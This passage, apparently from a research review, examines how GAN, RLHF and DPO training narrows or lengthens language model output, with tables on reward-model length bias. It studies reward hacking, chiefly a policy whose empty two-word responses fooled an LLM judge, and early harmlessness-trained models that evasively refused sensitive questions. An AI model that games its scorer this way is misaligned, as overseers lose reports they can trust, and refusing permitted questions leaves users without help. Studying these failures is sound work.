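A trained discriminator misses some differences that an ideal one would find, so part of the rise could come from differences becoming easier to detect rather than larger. The measure also counts every kind of difference, including a loss of variety. Still, adversarial training, which was meant to make generated text harder to tell from real text, made it easier.

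### Adversarial systems that kept up

ScratchGAN is evidence that adversarial training doesn't have to ruin a text generator. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained it without maximum-likelihood pretraining and found that it did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model on the distance between real and generated sentences. None of 50 runs with different random starting points collapsed. Large batches of 512 sentences, which make the policy gradient less noisy, helped most.

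The comparison somewhat favoured ScratchGAN, because the researchers chose its best version using the same distance measure as in the comparison, but chose the likelihood-trained model by perplexity. ScratchGAN's perplexity was much worse, at 154 against 42, and its output was also less varied according to the reverse score. Pretraining can't have caused the lower variety, since ScratchGAN started from random parameters, but the model may have learned less about the language.

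*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) made the strongest case for adversarial training by starting from much better models. The generator was GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model of similar size also trained on large amounts of text. The discriminator compared a real text with a generated one and estimated which was real. The generator was trained with PPO, which limits how much each update can change it. At the start of training, 30% of the texts it learned from were written by humans, and these received a fixed reward.

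Wu and colleagues compared TextGAIL with GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. TextGAIL did better overall across this range on captions, on writing sentences from given words and on finishing short stories, but the two systems did not differ significantly on news. When both systems searched for their most probable output, the share of distinct word pairs was 10.0% for TextGAIL and 8.7% for GPT-2 on sentences from given words, and 46.8% and 41.1% on story endings. Human judges preferred TextGAIL's story endings by 60.5% to 23.4% and its sentences from given words by 59.6% to 34.6%, but had no clear preference on captions or news.

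Rewarding the human texts resembles maximum-likelihood training, as the researchers acknowledge, and training broke down without them. It also broke down without PPO, as did SeqGAN's method when they applied it to the same pretrained models. The gains are therefore attributable only to the whole training method, but they do show that a text GAN can improve on maximum likelihood without losing variety.

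### What could have made the output narrower

These comparisons show that variety often fell, but they rarely report the discriminator's scores for the text that became more common. Without those scores, they can't show which feature of that text was rewarded, or whether the reward caused the change.

The update rule is one possible cause, and Choshen and colleagues proposed it as an explanation for the temperature results. In their translation system, training with an informative reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, and training with a constant reward raised it to 30.72. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* reports more mixed results. When a model adapted to a new kind of text, a constant reward raised the average probability of its most likely token by 115%, compared with 89% for an informative reward. On familiar text, the increases were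 1% with a constant reward and 25% with an informative one, so nearly all the sharpening there depended on the reward. Both studies used BLEU as the reward, and the results could differ with a discriminator.

A discriminator can also reward sharpening by mistake. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained discriminators on summaries that a likelihood-trained model generated at different temperatures. The table shows the average estimated probability that a summary was written by a human.

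| Discriminator's training samples | Human summaries | Generated at T = 0 | Generated at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| T = 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| T = 0, T = 1 and random tokens | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator trained on samples at T = 1, the usual setting, scored the model's most predictable summaries almost as high as human ones. A generator could more than triple its reward just by concentrating on its most likely words. Retraining the discriminator after the generator had narrowed its output would correct the error, as the second row suggests, but the retrained discriminator would then give higher scores to more random text. These summaries came from a frozen generator, so they show that narrowing could raise the reward but don't establish that it caused the loss of variety in earlier GANs.

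Scialom and colleagues responded by training both the generator and the discriminator on samples drawn at lower temperatures, and they corrected the generator's update for the change in sampling. They report better results than maximum likelihood on three tasks.

The form of the discriminator also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced TextGAIL's paired comparison with an ordinary discriminator that scored one text at a time, the share of distinct word pairs in sentences generated from given words fell from 9.5% to 8.4%, slightly below the likelihood-trained model's 8.7%. BLEU also fell below that model's. Both versions used the same update rule, so it can't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show what kinds of text the ordinary discriminator scored highly.

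Chen and colleagues printed some of the captions their discriminator scored after pretraining. It gave at most 0.1 to "an airplane parked on the ground in front of a building" and "a woman standing outside of a black car", and at least 0.9 to "a humongous jumbo jet with chain chair on the ground". The researchers considered the high-scoring captions better overall, though both lists contain plenty of nonsense. The plain captions would have given the generator almost no reward, which suggests that it may already have written that kind of caption too often.

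## Long answers as a way to score well with learned reward models, 2019–2026

There is little clear evidence that the text GANs ended their answers too early. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now the standard training method for language models, answers usually grow longer. RLHF replaces the discriminator with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two responses. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of RLHF on language models to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

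### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and train the reward model on them. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

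P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Equal rewards predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the rater chose, y_l is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Any feature that helps predict the winner lowers this loss. If raters choose the longer response more often than not, length is such a feature.

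In the last stage, developers freeze the reward model and train the language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(q(y | x)/q₀(y | x))

where q is the language model's probability for the response and q₀ is the starting model's. The second term is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual algorithm is PPO, as in TextGAIL.

The reward model scores the whole response once, so it does not create the survival bias that can arise when rewards are summed over tokens. The KL penalty is summed over tokens, but on average it lowers the reward, so if anything it favours shorter answers. Longer answers therefore most likely result from the reward model's scores.

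### How much of the reward gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says that early RLHF papers reported answers getting longer but mostly treated this as a by-product of PPO. The paper tests the reward model's role in this increase on three preference datasets: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and artificial conversations in which one response came from a prompt asking for a worse answer (RLCD). All the language models had 7 billion parameters.

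One study separated the effect of length from other causes of higher reward by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the average reward in each bin rose after training. A rise within a bin means that the trained model scores better than the starting model at the same length. The rest of the gain comes from the trained model writing longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
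|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise, because few of the responses before and after training fell into the same length bins. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length, so there was less to gain from extending them.

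These shares do not measure padding. A longer answer may contain more information, and this method attributes any reward for that information to length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. A panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI's models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts from each data set. The table shows how often the panel preferred the alternative to the starting model's answer.

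| Alternative to the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula based on a target length. The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer than the answers from the length formula and did much worse. Training for length therefore also changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. Performance on WebGPT and RLCD dropped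 without the penalty, which fits this idea.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

The preference data favoured long responses only slightly. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this as the reward model amplifying a mild imbalance in its data.

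To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair. For most pairs, the two scores stayed nearly equal, which means the model never learned to predict the rater's choice. In the few pairs with a large difference, the longer response usually scored higher, even when the rater had chosen the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model was right only 61.5% of the time, and always choosing the longer response was right 55.7% of the time, so that rule could easily make up most of what the model had learned.

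The amplification is also visible in *ODIN*, which used data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. Raters chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model matched their choice in 86.8% of these pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response. These figures imply that the model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all test pairs.

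The clearest evidence that the reward model, rather than PPO, was responsible for the longer answers came from changing the training data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. With the original data, PPO had lengthened answers from 203 tokens to 257. With the balanced data, the same procedure shortened them to 148, and the simulated raters preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

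Balancing did not work everywhere. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Changes to PPO itself, such as a stronger KL penalty or a reward for brevity, often limited the growth in length, but in every run that trained successfully, answers were still longer than the starting model's.

### How a weak correlation can produce long answers

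Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their length and described the correlation as strong, but the coefficients they report for three reward models are only 0.18 to 0.39. The lowest is for a reward model built on Alpaca, a small instruction-following model. Length accounts for about 3% of the variation in that reward model's scores, but training against it still made answers a third longer.

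A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is 50 tokens longer, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this preference with a straight line gives an extra log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for 50 tokens, or 0.008 per token. Suppose also that the starting model's answers have a bell-shaped distribution of lengths, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. The best response to a reward with a KL penalty is proportional to q₀ · exp(r/β), and for a straight line this moves the mean length by

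reward per token × variance of length / β

With β = 0.1, the shift is 0.008 × 1,600 / 0.1, or about 130 tokens, so a 60–40 preference more than doubles the average answer's length. With β = 0.5, the shift is about 26 tokens.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the starting model's answers would have reached 230 tokens. If the comparisons came from that model, raters saw almost no answers of that length, so the reward for them is extrapolated from shorter ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this as the general reason that learned rewards fail. They argue that strong optimisation moves the language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where features that merely correlate with quality can dominate the score.

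Shen and colleagues also tested how the KL penalty affected summaries of Reddit posts. Removing it made the summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

### The same growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The formula for the best response can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the language model itself:

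r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/q₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant, so developers can train the language model directly on the pairs, without having it generate text during training. The term β log(q/q₀) is DPO's implicit reward.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO also lengthens answers. In the dialogue data, the responses raters chose averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data.

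Park and colleagues then measured how well length explained the implicit reward. They found little or no correlation on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. They concluded that the length bias appears when the reward extrapolates beyond its training data.

The measurement may exaggerate this. For answers drawn from the trained model, the average of log(q/q₀) is a KL divergence, which adds up across tokens. Longer answers would therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the model had learned nothing about length in training. The doubling in length does not depend on this measurement and is the stronger evidence that a small difference in the data can grow during training.

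Park and colleagues' correction subtracts a penalty α from the reward for every token. In the DPO loss, this adds α times the difference in length to the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Training then gives less weight to pairs in which the rater chose the longer response and more to those in which the rater chose the shorter one. With the correction, answers stayed close to their original length. Among models with similar average lengths, it raised win rates by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

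Length seems to be one of the first things a model learns from preferences. In dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the corrected version's kept rising.

### Why the usual direction is the reverse of truncation

A truncated answer does badly in these comparisons because the rater sees it beside a complete one. Between two complete answers, the more detailed one often wins. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people tend to rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. A reward model with no correlation between length and reward would therefore misrepresent what people want.

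A frozen reward model has no reference length, so it gives a given 230-token answer the same score whether the language model writes such answers rarely or every time. A retrained discriminator, by contrast, can penalise answers that have grown longer than the reference texts.

Retraining the reward model may not solve the problem. *ODIN* credits Ziegler and colleagues with the idea of collecting new comparisons from the current language model, so that raters can reject answers that exploit the old scores. This is expensive, and if raters still choose the longer answer, the new reward model will learn the same preference over a wider range of lengths.

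Learned reward models can also favour short answers. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a critic, a model that estimates whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this drop was justified, because accuracy fell from 92% to 14%, but the critic also scored short answers higher than their accuracy warranted. As a result, training on its raw scores shortened answers by 35%. Two partial corrections for this bias changed the length by −4% and +13%, while the strongest correction went too far and lengthened answers by 34%.

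### When the optimiser lengthens answers

Some growth in length may not come from the reward's preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial tasks with many different scorers and no effective KL penalty. With every scorer, average answer length grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 for law and 2,400 for finance. All the scorers might favour detail, but the similar growth also suggests a cause in the shared training set-up. The researchers did not test which explanation was right, or whether the extra text was useful.

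One known cause of long answers lies in GRPO, a common alternative to PPO. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard version then divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives −0.01 per token and one of 1,000 tokens receives −0.001, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, training encourages each token of the shorter ones more strongly.

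Responses can grow longer even when the reward checks only the final result and ignores length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, credits Liu and colleagues with finding a bias that "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". The review treats this bias and the length bias of reward models as separate causes of verbosity.

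The two causes call for different remedies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which answers keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat. It recommends changing how the program averages the loss and leaving the reward alone. It offers two options, which aren't interchangeable because they treat length differently. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by each answer's length. The other option averages the loss over the tokens within each answer first, which keeps the division that Liu and colleagues criticise. It can still help if it replaces a scheme that pools all the tokens in a batch, where a long answer counts for more in total.

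Changing only the averaging and keeping the reward fixed would show how much the optimiser contributes to answer length. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues instead changed the preference data and kept PPO the same. The answers became shorter, so the reward was the main cause in that case.

### Taking length out of the reward

*ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs computed from the same internal features. Their sum predicts the rater's choice, while extra loss terms push one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The researchers then discard the length output and train the language model on the other. The remaining output had a correlation of only −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained with this output.

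The correction was incomplete, even though the new score's correlation with length was only −0.03. It agreed with raters in 82.4% of pairs where they had chosen the longer response and 45.4% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. The new score therefore ranked the longer response higher about 73% of the time, down from 78% before the correction but still more often than the raters did (66%). One possible reason is that *ODIN* measures correlation across responses to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training.

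Shen and colleagues used a second, smaller model to absorb the bias. They trained it jointly with the main reward model but added noise to its input, which disrupted the meaning of the text, so the smaller model relied on crude features such as length. They then kept only the main model. With the Alpaca-based model, answers grew by 14% instead of 34%. Human judges preferred answers trained with the new reward in 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, counting ties as half. The correlation with length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14.

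Both methods leave the shape of the length bias unexamined or treat it as a straight line. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network, which could learn a curve, to predict the reward from length alone. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. They then trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions, alternating between training the network and the reward model.

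The levelling off suggests that a frozen scorer does not keep rewarding extra length at a constant rate. If the reward is flat beyond 100 tokens, going from 200 to 400 brings no gain. But the curve describes average responses, and a language model under training may still find long answers that score well.

The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, then trained the language model on them with DPO. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, and the win rates include a correction for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this correction raises GPT-4's agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

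| Reward model | Average tokens | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 227 | 57.7% |
| *ODIN* | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2% |

On the test pairs, the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher about 65% of the time. The model with the fitted curve did so about 57% of the time, close to the raters' 58%. The new method's designers ran this comparison themselves. When they repeated it on a 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve again did best, with *ODIN* second.

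### Newer reward models and biases that move

Developers have since put much more effort into the data. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the most robust recent reward models used 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a rewrite of the correct answer that averaged 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

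| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa failed to distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and scored the correct one higher mainly when it was much longer. All four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers overcorrected when trying to remove the old bias toward long answers. The way they lengthened the solutions could also explain the result. They asked a language model to make each solution two to three times longer, and the newer reward models may have given lower scores because of padding or mistakes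 that this introduced.

On RewardBench 2, a broad set of test responses, reward correlated positively with length for DeBERTa (0.61) and for two of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B (0.27) and AllenAI-Llama-8B (0.37), so the result does not mean that these models favour short answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the five models' correlations had an average magnitude of only 0.10, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues had measured on different prompts.

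Correcting for length can also make another bias more rewarding. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against Skywork-Llama-8B, using GRPO with a per-token penalty. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, made that confidence a worse predictor of correctness, and lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%, though not on multiple-choice questions. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without the penalty.

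Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take up tokens, and that reward models already give higher scores to confident answers. Fein and colleagues had found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. The explanation accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the wrong answers. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to work out the answer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

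Checks on the reward model alone can miss such problems. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the effect of length from responses of similar size and subtracts it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that this method raised average scores on a standard test by 3.11 points across 33 reward models. In the retest, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

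Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Evaluations of twelve showed that the trained language model had improved, but did not track which other features had changed. The reviewers recommend training at least two different language models on the corrected reward and measuring the length of their answers, their confidence and their tendency to agree with the user.

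## Stock phrases and empty short answers under preference rewards and model judges

Learned reward models usually favour long answers, but some have rewarded short or interchangeable ones. An early case came from harmlessness training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies.

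Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. To get a very good harmlessness score, a model probably only had to recognise harmful requests and give a reply such as "I can't answer that".

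The labelling method helps explain why raters rarely mark down a noncommittal reply. Raters asked to pick the more harmful of two replies find nothing to object to in a refusal, whereas a thoughtful reply may contain a detail that a user could misuse. Suppose a refusal always gets a reward of 1, and a careful explanation gets 2 if nothing in it looks harmful and −4 if something does. The explanation then has a higher expected reward only if it looks harmful less than one time in six.

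The model also learned from the comparisons what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Beyond the first turn of a conversation, it never learned how to answer a harmful request in a sophisticated way, such as by explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it. Reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons tended to prefer the less helpful reply, predicting the helpfulness comparisons significantly worse than chance. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

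*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. This model was given the conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, and estimated which reply was better. Models trained on these labels were almost never evasive. With too much training, however, they added comforting boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

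The follow-up still used human raters to compare the trained models, but now told them to prefer a thoughtful harmless reply to an evasive one. Under these instructions, the harmlessness scores of a model trained on the older human comparisons fell late in training. The researchers suspect the model was becoming more evasive, because its reward model had learned from raters who favoured evasion.

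### Recurring stories and metaphors

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked for repetition across 4,374 stories, 1,458 from each of three OpenAI models. The prompts asked for a story, folktale or political allegory and varied the intended audience and the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. A program then grouped stories that shared distinctive vocabulary.

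Most stories from the two older models fitted no coherent group, but those from the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, fell into many specific groups, including one about a man called Kofi, a tree and a village. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred in its stories, whatever kind of author the prompt described. Hamilton compared this with mode collapse in GANs and suspected that too much alignment training had caused it.

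The comparison between models only partly supports that explanation. According to Hamilton, the oldest model was trained only on example answers, while the middle one also went through RLHF. Yet the middle model did not show the pattern. The cause could therefore be gpt-3.5-turbo's additional conversational training or some other difference between the models.

In a later study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, drawing 50 responses from each to 100 open-ended requests. They converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two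 versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Responses to unrelated requests make a weak baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remained after correcting for the baseline.

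Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%. (Some responses offered several metaphors.) Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how many people would also compare time to a river. The dialogue researchers could compare how often their model and real people said "I don't know". Such a comparison is part of one definition of "slop", which *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) takes from earlier work. The definition covers character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions that are orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text.

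### Which stage of training narrows the text

If preference rewards caused this sameness, it should increase when preference training begins. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts. The base model from the other family was then used to measure how predictable the stories were. The table shows the change in average surprisal per token compared with stories from each model's own base version.

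| Stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After preference training with DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on examples lowered the perplexity of Zephyr's stories from about 8.2 to 4.9, and preference training then barely changed it. By this measure, the stories became more predictable before any preference reward was involved. Some of the change may be an improvement, since a base model's stories are also surprising when they ramble or contain mistakes.

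Preference training had a larger role by a second measure, in which each family's stories became more familiar to its final model at every stage, including after DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers given after alignment had essentially the same meaning. Agreement is less worrying there than in fiction because many of these questions have a correct answer.

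Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models' outputs were more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning on examples could raise or lower their variety towards the target's.

### Raters' preference for familiar wording

Preference data can still reward stock phrases if raters like them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term typicality bias for a tendency to prefer familiar text regardless of its other merits. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a data set with separate ratings for the correctness and helpfulness of each response. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. To measure how familiar each response's wording was, they computed its average log-probability per token under two large base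 models.

Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. A response's predicted chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more probable than the other response than when it was one standard deviation less probable. However, even when two responses were equally correct, the more probable one may have been clearer or better organised, which would have given raters good reason to prefer it.

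The researchers describe the resulting reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log q₀(y | x)

where r_true is the response's real value, q₀ is the starting model's probability for it and α is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for a noise term that depends only on the prompt.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best response under a KL penalty gives a distribution proportional to

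q₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good responses, only the first factor matters. Its exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so it has the same kind of effect as a lower temperature. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the bias is in the judgments the reward model is supposed to predict.

The strength of the effect depends on how log-probability is measured. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, use the average per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole response. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is four times as likely to tell one joke as another equally good one of the same length. Putting α = 0.57 into the formula without adjusting for this difference gives an exponent of 6.7, which turns the ratio of 4 to 1 into about 11,000 to 1.

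If the reward depends on the average instead, the exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). The exponent is about 1.3 for a 20-token joke, which lowers the ratio to 6 to 1, and 1.03 for a 200-token response. The measured bias therefore suggests a mild narrowing of long texts at this penalty strength, and a severe one only if the penalty is much weaker.

The trained models could still produce varied text. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. Across the models tested, this raised a diversity score for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, while a quality score given by another language model hardly changed (84.0 and 82.8). Most of the gain came from asking for several jokes, since asking for five without probabilities scored 58.8. For poems, the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain: the scores were 11.4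 for a single request, 18.3 for a list and 21.9 for a list with probabilities.

Language models used as judges do not necessarily share the raters' preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each model in their study choose the better of two stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but the models' estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. The data do not rule out an increase of up to about five points between the most different stories. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories appeared.

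It also introduced a cruder fault. When asked which story was "more creative", one Zephyr judge preferred a version with the words in random order to the original 87% of the time.

### A judge that accepted answers with nothing in them

An error by a model judge can ruin a training run if the policy, the language model being trained, learns to exploit it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this from training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The judge was a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which stayed frozen. It received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and answered "yes" if the response matched the reference or "no" if it didn't. A "yes" earned the policy a reward of 1 and a "no" earned 0.

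During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases, its entire response was a two-word heading introducing a line of reasoning. Nearly all the other responses were a one-sentence promise to solve the problem. None of the responses gave an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of them correct.

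The run used a KL penalty with a strength of only 0.01. Suppose the starting model would have given one of these empty responses once in a million attempts. The penalty for producing it every time would be 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14. With a 90% chance of earning a reward of 1, the empty response would still average 0.76 after the penalty, ignoring the reward rescaling that the run also used. A real attempt would have to pass more than three-quarters of the time to do better.

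These responses are a much clearer example of truncation as a strategy than anything in the text GAN experiments. The policy controlled when it stopped, the short responses became dominant during training, and we know the scorer rewarded them. The only missing figure is how often the judge accepted the starting model's real attempts. Under the assumptions above, empty responses would have been the better strategy unless the judge already accepted more than about three-quarters of those attempts.

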